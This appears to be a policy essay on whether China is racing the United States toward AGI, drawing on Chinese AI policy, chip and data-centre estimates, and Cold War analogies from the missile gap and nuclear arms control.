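Chinese leaders want to be ahead in AI. In its 2017 development plan, the government set a goal for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China must occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. In February 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". Gao was also framing AI as a race, though between major powers rather than between democracies and autocracies.

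A country can want to lead in AI without trying to build AGI first. The AI+ Initiative of 2025, China's most detailed statement of AI strategy, aims to spread AI through the economy, much as the 2015 Internet+ plan aimed to spread the internet. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in it. The initiative's most urgent aims are economic growth and relief from the country's demographic problems. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. On that view, a country benefits from AI by using it widely, and inventing the best version a few months early matters much less.

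In the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, the government promises to explore paths towards developing AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The newsletter article *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* points to a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023, and calls the new wording deliberately cautious because "exploring pathways" does not commit Beijing to a date or method. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which sounds much less dramatic.

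Readers of the plan disagree about its tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese business publication, calls it "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) emphasises a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to support China's bid to lead in AI and other technologies. It quotes the researcher Meicen Sun, who recalls that five years earlier Chinese policymakers mainly worried about falling too far behind the United States.

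Both readings can be right, because China's ambitions are mostly about using AI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* describes a government that puts wide adoption ahead of an exclusive focus on the most advanced models. But adoption includes the armed forces. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, drones and networked information. A cautious sentence about AGI therefore won't do much to reassure American planners who worry about Chinese drones.

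### The companies' ambitions and money

Some Chinese companies have bolder aims than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but they have had far less money than American companies. Transformer puts Zhipu's total fundraising at about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, according to figures Abiri cites.

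Private investment figures leave out state money, which matters more in China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement that it would invest 1 trillion yuan, or roughly $140 billion. An announced total isn't comparable to one year's private investment, but it makes the gap look smaller than twelve to one.

Chinese scientists also disagree about what AGI would be. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that making language models larger will produce it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think real AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. A Chinese lab that promises AGI may therefore mean a different machine from the one OpenAI has in mind, and perhaps one that would take longer to build.

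### The gap in chips

Companies can exaggerate their ambitions, so it helps to look at their large data centres, which are hard to hide. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite photographs to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated the computers' maximum power use from the number and size of the cooling units, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably there.

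Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has the computing capacity of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a wide 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times the capacity of the central estimate. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth as much as Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now.

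China's chip supply explains much of this. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia. They expect its chips to improve substantially by 2030 but think export controls will probably prevent it from catching up. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

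These numbers are good evidence of China's capabilities but ambiguous evidence of its aims. A country that wanted to race but couldn't get the chips would look much like one with no interest in racing. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Supporters of export controls can reply that this proves the controls are working.

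Beijing's use of the chips it has is more revealing. A government determined to build AGI first would probably pool its chips in one project, but Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. Chinese companies also publish the weights of some of their best models, so anyone, including Americans, can download them. A state that expected AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage would be unlikely to allow this. Rendall and colleagues likewise see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

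Some evidence points the other way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. Publishing model weights is also a sensible way for a company in second place to win customers, so a Chinese company that took the lead might stop publishing them.

### The gap in models

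Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the difference in chips would suggest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first matched the score of each major open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on a combined index of tests. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier.

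The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. It grew by a day each day for the next 29 days because no better open-weight model came out, so any single figure depends on when in the release cycle it is measured. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag of about four months for open models in general. These figures measure how far open models trail closed ones, and not every open model is Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison. He also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

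The gap between Chinese and American models may now be widening. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Chinese companies had stayed close by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting more in data centres just outside China, and training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. In November, Washington and the American labs acted against all three.

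If Parekh is right, China kept close to America partly by learning from American models. A company can follow a few months behind a rival this way, but it can't overtake, because once it catches up it has nothing left to copy. A gap of three months is therefore weak evidence that China could win a race. It does suggest that if American companies stopped, Chinese ones would catch up fairly soon and then have to advance on their own, with far fewer chips. Chinese technology leaders seem aware of this. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) describes how, in January, months before the latest restrictions, they played down hopes of catching up.

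### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", circulated in May 2025 and published as a book chapter in 2026, makes the fullest case that China isn't racing. It disputes the story that China is racing the United States to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the story differs in important respects from how people in China describe AI.

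The public record mostly supports him on that claim. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. China's AI+ Initiative and Five-Year Plan contain nothing comparable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum went further in 2025, writing that despite talk of a race to AGI, there wasn't one yet. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who studies Chinese technology policy, told Transformer that Americans tell a heroic story in which one lab reaches AGI and opens a new era for humanity. He doesn't see that "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion.

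But "fiction" is too strong a word for the wider competition. Abiri, who teaches law in China and dislikes the race narrative, thinks Beijing, too, gives up some regulation for speed. His main example is China's July 2023 rules for generative AI. Regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft but kept security assessments and political censorship. Reuters judged the final version "far less onerous". The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

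Chinese discussion has also changed since Ó hÉigeartaigh first circulated the essay. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, and AGI entered the Five-Year Plan five months later. Even so, in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues saw no clear public sign that China was trying to get there first. That seems a fair reading, but a large secret programme might not appear in public documents at all.

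A supporter of the entente strategy could accept nearly all of this without changing their position much. Amodei's fear would still apply without a Chinese state race, because DeepSeek or Moonshot could build very powerful AI for commercial reasons and the CCP could then take control of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is much more damaging to officials who justify haste by describing a Chinese crash programme, as Altman did in 2017. If no such programme exists, America has more time than they say and good reason not to provoke one.

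### Reactions to words and reactions to controls

Chinese officials often complain about the United States, but mostly about what it does rather than what it says. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was seeking "technological hegemony". He accused it of obstructing other countries' progress and putting up technological barriers. He most likely had in mind the broad chip controls that the United States had imposed nine months earlier.

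Zhang also objected to "exclusive small clubs", which comes closer to an objection to the democracy-versus-autocracy framing, since China can't join a coalition of democracies without changing its political system. But the phrase fits the controls just as well, because America's partners had joined in enforcing them.

Xi's remarks are no easier to interpret. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software. He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips, so Xi would have wanted them to make their own however Americans described his government.

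The clearest evidence of rhetoric's effect comes from Samm Sacks, who heard a Chinese participant in Shanghai in 2025 complain that the opening line of America's AI Action Plan made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. Someone who proposes slower releases in Beijing has to explain why China should hold back while America openly seeks dominance. American legislators who support safety rules face the same question about China.

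If this happens often, the framing could reduce safety in China even if no Chinese leader orders a race. People who favour caution would lose arguments inside ministries and companies, and outsiders would seldom hear about it. But we can't conclude from the story that China dropped or weakened any rule. The Action Plan also recommended stricter enforcement of chip controls, so the participant may have been reacting to more than the opening line. That line doesn't mention democracy, so the remark is evidence about race framing in general. A Chinese technology commentator's complaint about Amodei's slowdown plan in September 2026 is also hard to attribute to framing alone, since he objected to an appeal for cooperation that came with a policy of keeping China behind.

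The growth of Chinese talk about superintelligence might be another effect of American language, since Americans were talking about it first. It might equally be a response to DeepSeek's success in early 2025, or to the rapid improvement of models everywhere, which Chinese engineers can see for themselves.

### The drive for chip self-reliance

China's effort to make its own chips left a trail of dates, so it offers a better test than speeches do.

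| Period | American words | American measures | Chinese steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–16 | – | – | First national chip fund |
| 2017–21 | Warnings that China could win an AI race | Sanctions on Huawei | AI development plan; second chip fund |
| 2022–23 | Talk of AGI spreads among Biden's officials | Broad chip controls, then tighter ones | Limits on gallium and germanium exports; work starts at Horinger |
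| 2024 | Aschenbrenner and Amodei call for democracies to win | Further tightening | Third chip fund |
| 2025 | Action Plan declares a race for dominance | Action Plan recommends stricter enforcement | Xi urges mastery of chips; AI+ Initiative |
| 2026 | Trump says whoever wins AI wins | Looser chip sales in January, new curbs in November | Five-Year Plan; pressure on labs to use Chinese chips |

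China's effort to become self-reliant in technology began before the warnings of an AI race and the controls on AI chips. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that China's ambitions in advanced technology go back decades. American policy and rhetoric therefore didn't create the wish for self-reliance.

The controls probably made the effort more urgent. Abiri writes that Chinese companies responded by stockpiling chips, using cloud computing to get around the rules, and speeding up their own development. DeepSeek trained its models on a weaker Nvidia chip and made up some of the difference with more efficient methods. Werner adds that Beijing sped up work on chipmaking tools and changed its tax incentives to encourage research. Trump tried to cripple Huawei in his first term, and it is now at the centre of China's AI industry, according to a *New York Times*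 report that Parekh cites.

These are the responses you would expect to the controls, since a company that can't buy a chip has to find another one. The third chip fund, in May 2024, also came before Aschenbrenner and Amodei published their essays about democracies winning. Language could still have had an effect, because Americans had been describing a clash of political systems since at least 2021, when Pepinsky and Weiss argued against that description. But nothing in the timing suggests that the speeches added much to the effect of the controls.

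Researchers would learn more from a period in which the language stayed hostile while the measures softened. Early 2026 came close, because the Trump administration still described a race for dominance but loosened the controls on chip sales to China in January. If Chinese leaders wanted domestic chips only because China couldn't buy American ones, they should have lost interest. Yet in April, USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from the same commission that had recommended an American AGI programme, described them as still pressing AI labs to use domestic hardware. They had put no similar pressure on labs over distillation, which also depends on American technology.

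This could mean that hostile language keeps the drive going. It could also mean that a customer who has lost a supplier once doesn't trust it again, especially when Washington might reverse the policy at any time, as it did in November. Or Beijing may want to guarantee Huawei a market. One episode isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. For most of the period since 2017, hostile words and hostile measures arrived together, so their effects can't be distinguished.

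Chinese leaders don't publish records of their private discussions. Abiri notes that scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and successive versions of its rules, so their evidence is more circumstantial than it is for Washington. Public statements can mislead, because an official may blame American hostility for something China was going to do anyway, or may keep quiet about a speech that alarmed the whole Politburo. Satellite photographs are harder to fake. They show that workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, but not whether the people who ordered the work were thinking about chip controls, ChatGPT or American speeches.

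## Past weapons races against overestimated rivals

Nobody can yet check American beliefs about China's AI plans against the private records of Chinese leaders, but historians can better check the beliefs behind some older races. Twice in the twentieth century, first with the atomic bomb and then with the long-range missile, Americans hurried to build a weapon because they thought a hostile dictatorship was ahead or close behind, and later learned that it wasn't. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Belfield and Ruhl use these cases to warn officials against panicking over claims of an AI race.

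### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists when war broke out. According to IEER's *Always the Target*, many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project, America's programme to build an atomic bomb, did so mainly because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first.

Germany's leaders decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in June 1942. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project that September, so the Americans did most of their work after Germany had dropped out of the race.

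The British may have had hints of this. According to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular history, a Norwegian informant reported in the summer of 1942 that a plant in Norway was sending its heavy water, a material for nuclear experiments, to only two addresses. This suggested research rather than a bomb factory, but the British didn't tell the Americans. Even if they had, the report would not have ruled out another German plant that nobody knew about. Preston (2017) writes that Allied intelligence came in fragments, and that the Allies learned there was no threat only shortly before Germany surrendered. The clearest evidence came in November 1944, when an Allied team in Strasbourg found papers showing that German scientists were nowhere near a bomb.

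Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project that year because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical study, he recalls that he soon doubted his presence was justified but stayed because the Germans might find a shortcut. Near the end of 1944 he learned that they had given up long before, and he resigned. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. American officials nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons, according to an interview summary at Digital Commonwealth, an online archive.

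In a 1985 essay, Rotblat wrote that some colleagues stayed on the project because they were curious whether the bomb would work, and others because they hoped it would shorten the war with Japan. He also remembered Groves, the head of the project, saying in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This is one man's memory after four decades, but if it is right, Groves already saw the Soviet Union as an ideological enemy before Nazi Germany was defeated.

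The scientists were right about Nazism but overestimated the German bomb programme. Ideology alone didn't frighten them. Japan was also a hostile dictatorship, yet Rotblat said they never worried about a Japanese bomb. They feared Germany because they respected its physicists. Because a Nazi bomb would have been so terrible, weak evidence of one was enough for them to start work, but they needed near proof that there was no threat before they would stop. Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to start, given what they knew in 1942. Fear of Germany can't justify the work done after the end of 1944.

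### The missile gap

The fear of Soviet missiles grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* includes a declassified CIA history of the episode and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many and were building them in batches of ten. By 1956 the official forecast was that the Soviets would have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

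CIA economists then studied photographs of the planes' tail numbers. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none in between. The factory was making the planes in batches of five, so the Soviets were building only about half as many as the forecast assumed.

The agencies dropped the bomber forecast only after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A month later they predicted that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by the end of 1962. Kaplan writes that Air Force analysts had kept the old number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". The number had come partly from a calculation of what the Soviets would need to destroy a long list of American targets.

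In February 1960 the agencies issued these forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers. The last row shows what American analysts later concluded the Soviets had.

| | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Army and Navy analysts were closer, but that August they still expected about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and 200 in mid-1963.

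The first Soviet ICBM worked well but was too cumbersome to deploy widely and could not be kept fueled for long. Soviet leaders probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a declassified intelligence estimate. Analysts had worked out what Soviet factories could build but missed the decision to hold back production.

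Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the overestimate of Soviet missiles by announcing in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact that June. Two years later Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the boasts were a bluff. The episode is an imperfect parallel for race framing, since Khrushchev was boasting about missiles, not political systems. It is also limited evidence that one government's words can alarm another into building weapons, because the Soviets really had tested an ICBM and launched a satellite. The CIA's *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) attributes the overestimate mostly to those achievements and to public comparisons between what the Soviets might build and what America planned to build. The CIA had its own forecasts to defend, but it was right that the comparison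 was misleading.

American satellites settled the question. The first successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy-plane flights combined. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force insisted that there had been about 50. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser whom Belfield and Ruhl quote, remembered the agencies' estimate as "exactly four", but that figure came from later analysis.

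### What America built

After Sputnik, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By 1961 it had roughly forty operational ICBMs, ten times the Soviet number. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as defence secretary, McNamara (1967) listed an American arsenal of 1,000 Minuteman launchers underground, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. He said planners had to assume "a worst plausible case", and admitted that America would have needed a smaller arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

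The supposed missile gap doesn't fully explain the American missile buildup, because the Kennedy administration settled on 1,000 Minutemen after it knew the gap didn't exist. Work at Los Alamos had also continued after the original reason for it was gone.

The Soviet force also grew, and a later estimate in State Department records put it at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. If the Soviets were responding to the American build-up, the fear of a missile gap was partly self-fulfilling. But they had begun work on their second-generation missiles in about 1958, before America had deployed any ICBMs, so they would probably have built many of them anyway.

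### Who gained from the exaggeration

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder argues that countries inflate foreign threats because a few groups, such as arms makers or a branch of the armed forces, gain a great deal from a hard line, while the burden is spread thinly over everyone else. These groups also know more about the threat than the public does, so few people can contradict them. By trading support, they can end up with a bigger programme than any of them wanted alone. Leaders may also come to believe the exaggerations. Rendall and colleagues draw on Snyder when they discuss the technology industry's lobbying over China.

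The missile gap fits his account well. The Air Force supplied most of the data on Soviet bombers and missiles, and a large Soviet force justified a larger Air Force budget. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, produced the lowest forecasts. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made America's Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing many Soviet missile tests. Symington, who wanted to run for president, took the charge to the head of the CIA and then to Eisenhower. An intelligence committee investigated the charge and found nothing to support it.

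Politicians had little reason to question such claims in public. John F. Kennedy was using the phrase "missile gap" by August 1958, according to the encyclopedia entry *Missile gap*. Military Wiki reports that the CIA told him and Lyndon Johnson in July 1960 that the agencies disagreed. Eisenhower had good reasons to resist the alarm, but he couldn't explain them without revealing the U-2 flights and a radar in Turkey.

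Independent experts were wrong too. After 1958 the RAND Corporation, which worked for the Air Force, no longer received the joint estimates and relied on Air Force figures. Its strategists checked their conclusions against a Soviet attack with only 150 to 250 missiles. They thought this assumption was cautious, but didn't know that some agencies expected just 50.

Snyder's account explains the start of the Manhattan Project less well. The refugee physicists had privileged knowledge, but they feared Hitler and weren't looking for contracts.

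### What ideology added

The Air Force expected 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, while the Navy expected 200. Their budgets explain this difference better than ideology, since both services were anti-communist. But a shared view of Soviet aims may help explain why every forecast was too high. Kaplan writes that even the CIA analysts who had disproved the bomber gap never doubted that the Soviets were out to attack America.

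That belief led some officers in the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, to treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment. When photographs showed no missiles, they said the Soviets were hiding them in barns and medieval monasteries. Eisenhower opposed communism as well, but he had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him sceptical of the missile gap.

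The alarm also spread through arguments about the arms race that didn't mention political systems. In a famous 1959 article, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that a surprise attack could destroy America's ability to retaliate. Kaplan thinks the article made the fear respectable among intellectuals because it described an almost mechanical balance of forces rather than a communist conspiracy.

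### Rivals that people underestimated

Britain was slow to rearm after Hitler came to power, partly because its leaders misjudged his aims. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* describes the eventual British and American build-ups as "last-minute". This mistake did far more harm than the missile gap, since Germany went on to conquer most of Europe. But overestimating a rival can lead to concessions as well as a build-up. By the Munich crisis of 1938, British officials were exaggerating the strength of the German air force, which made them readier to give Hitler what he wanted.

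The shock of having underestimated a rival can also start an arms race. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, and within months President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

Keith Brewer, the head of naval intelligence, refused for years to believe that the Soviets had the bomb. He had worked on the American one and, according to Kaplan, couldn't accept that another nation, least of all the Soviet Union, had the brains to do the same. Contempt for a rival can therefore lead officials to underestimate a threat, just as fear can lead them to overestimate it. Because of Brewer's record, other agencies distrusted the Navy's missile forecasts by 1960, even though those forecasts were among the most accurate.

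The agencies had overestimated one kind of Soviet missile while apparently underestimating Soviet plans for another. In September 1961 they sharply cut their count of Soviet ICBMs, but they also reported 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe, and conceded that the Soviets seemed to want more of these than the agencies had expected.

Which mistake is worse depends on what racing costs. Suppose that racing costs *R*, and that falling behind a rival who is really racing costs *L*. If racing reliably prevents defeat, it is worthwhile when

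chance that the rival is racing > *R* ÷ *L*

If a Nazi monopoly on the bomb counts as a loss of 100 and the Manhattan Project as a loss of 5, the project was worth starting as long as the chance of a German bomb programme was above 5 per cent. If an AI race is so likely to end in loss of control that *R*, the expected loss from racing, is 40, the chance of a rival programme has to exceed 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could defend the physicists of 1942 and still demand much better evidence about China before racing.

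### Harder to count than missiles

CEPA notes that in earlier races, anyone who could count the battleships, missiles or bombs knew who was ahead. American analysts still got the number of Soviet missiles badly wrong, and AI advances are harder to count and easy to fake. Missy Cummings, an AI expert whom Belfield and Ruhl quote, warns that a country could pretend to have made an advance and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that may be impossible.

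However, some of the evidence is much better than it was in 1960. Americans couldn't test a Soviet missile, but anyone can download and test China's open-weight models, and independent researchers can study its data centres in commercial satellite photographs. Secret models are still hard to assess, as are decisions like the one Soviet leaders made in about 1958. The closest parallel to the missile gap is the claim that China has a secret crash programme to build AGI, which the public record doesn't support.

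Countries can also underestimate their rivals. In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl reassured readers that America and its allies dominated the chip supply chain, important AI research and AI talent, though they warned against complacency. The lead in chips has lasted, but Chinese models have since come closer to American ones than readers of that article would have expected.

Private companies now hold much of the relevant information, and some combine the roles of Air Force intelligence and the missile maker. They know the technology best, warn officials about the rival, and sell the product. This makes the kind of exaggeration Snyder describes more likely. But the companies' interests conflict, as those of the armed services did. Nvidia and Anthropic, for example, have taken opposing positions on chip exports. A senator today can also compare several public estimates, while Symington had to rely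 on leaks and secret briefings.

Correcting an overestimate of a rival would probably slow AI development less than it could have slowed the missile buildup. The government was the only American customer for ICBMs, so it could have ordered fewer once it knew the rival's true strength. AI companies also race one another, and they would continue even if everyone agreed that China was far behind.

An American company that hurries because it overestimates China might also help China catch up. Belfield and Ruhl point out that the Soviets built their bomb sooner because they could steal secrets from the Manhattan Project. Chinese developers could likewise steal or distil the better model that the American company rushed to build.

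## US–Soviet arms control: agreements between ideological enemies

In 1960, many American officials believed the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in missiles. Three years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests, and they signed several more arms control treaties before the Cold War ended. For most of that time, each still saw the other's political system as a threat.

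Critics of the democracy-versus-autocracy framing can use this history to argue that the United States could make an AI agreement with CCP-governed China. But the history also counts against their claim that hostility between political systems makes cooperation very hard, because Washington and Moscow reached agreements despite that hostility.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | Did it hold? |
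|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban (1963) | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Their own instruments | Yes, apart from debris that leaked from some underground tests |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | International inspectors | Mostly, though Iraq cheated and North Korea left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites | Mostly, until America withdrew in 2002 |
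| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Yes, but warheads multiplied |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspections | No, the Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors on site | For more than 20 years; America left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |

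### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. No country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first and controls set up later. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained, and international control was impossible without Soviet participation.

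Ideology was part of the problem, since foreign inspectors would have had to travel freely around a closed police state. But the plan also asked the Soviet Union to stop its nuclear work while America still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Stalin had ordered a crash programme the previous August and would probably have refused any plan that left him without a bomb, whoever proposed it.

Salib's warning that China won't accept permanent second place applies well to the Soviet Union in 1946. Rendall and colleagues note that modern proposals to put advanced AI research under an international monopoly face some of the obstacles that defeated the Baruch Plan.

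### Eight years of argument about inspections

Nuclear testing became a public issue in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll exploded with almost twice the expected force. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Talks on a ban began the next year. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the talks took eight years, and the most persistent obstacle was detecting secret tests.

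The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, told President Eisenhower in 1956 that nobody could hide a nuclear explosion, so a ban needed no inspectors. Eisenhower replied that the vast Soviet landmass could conceal all but the largest tests. Two years later, experts from eight countries designed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring stations on land and ten at sea. But new American tests showed that the experts' methods were less able to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes than they had thought. Inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor, and the Soviet government regarded such visits as espionage, according to the encyclopedia entry *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

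The two sides then haggled over the number of inspections. America eventually said it could accept seven a year, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. They also disagreed about who should run the system. In 1961 Moscow proposed replacing its single administrator with a council of one Western, one Communist and one neutral member, who could act only if all three agreed. Khrushchev had told the journalist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men, a belief that would make it hard to accept any inspector.

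Meanwhile, America, Britain and the Soviet Union paused nuclear testing from November 1958 without inspections, relying on public statements. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bombs during the pause, which lasted almost three years. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later, so it must have spent months preparing. An unverified pause between enemies can evidently last for a while, but one side can secretly prepare to resume and choose when the pause ends.

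Khrushchev broke the deadlock in July 1963 by proposing a test ban that left out underground tests. Each side already trusted its own equipment to detect other kinds of tests, so the dispute over inspections no longer mattered. The negotiators finished the treaty in ten days.

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout but did little to limit the arms race, as the Nuclear Museum points out. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. The two countries failed to ban underground tests partly because weapons laboratories wanted to continue testing and many senators would have opposed a complete ban. But mistrust was also a large part of the reason, since the two sides remained four inspections a year apart. Enmity therefore probably made the agreement much weaker than it could have been.

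### Kennedy's change of tone

The months before the treaty come close to the most useful test of framing, a case where a leader's language changes but the balance of power does not. On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy gave a speech asking Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He still called communism "profoundly repugnant", but he said that no social system was so evil that its people lacked virtue. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Khrushchev made his offer three weeks later.

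This sequence is what critics of hostile language would expect, but it isn't a clean test of their view because Kennedy also promised to stop testing in the atmosphere as long as other countries did. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* adds that Khrushchev had already accepted an invitation to talks that the Americans and British sent in April. The Cuban missile crisis had also brought both countries close to nuclear war eight months before the speech. Khrushchev was already looking for a deal, though the speech may have helped him move faster.

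### Treaties that satellites could check

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was easier for the superpowers to agree on because it mostly limited other countries. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, while all other members promised not to acquire any and to let inspectors into their civilian nuclear plants. America and the Soviet Union had opposing ideologies, but both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. America and China might find a similar shared interest in keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists.

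The 1972 agreements limited the superpowers' own weapons. SALT I froze the number of silos for intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for America and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. It also capped submarine launch tubes. The Soviet Union got higher limits, but America had more bombers and was well ahead in fitting missiles with several warheads, each with its own target.

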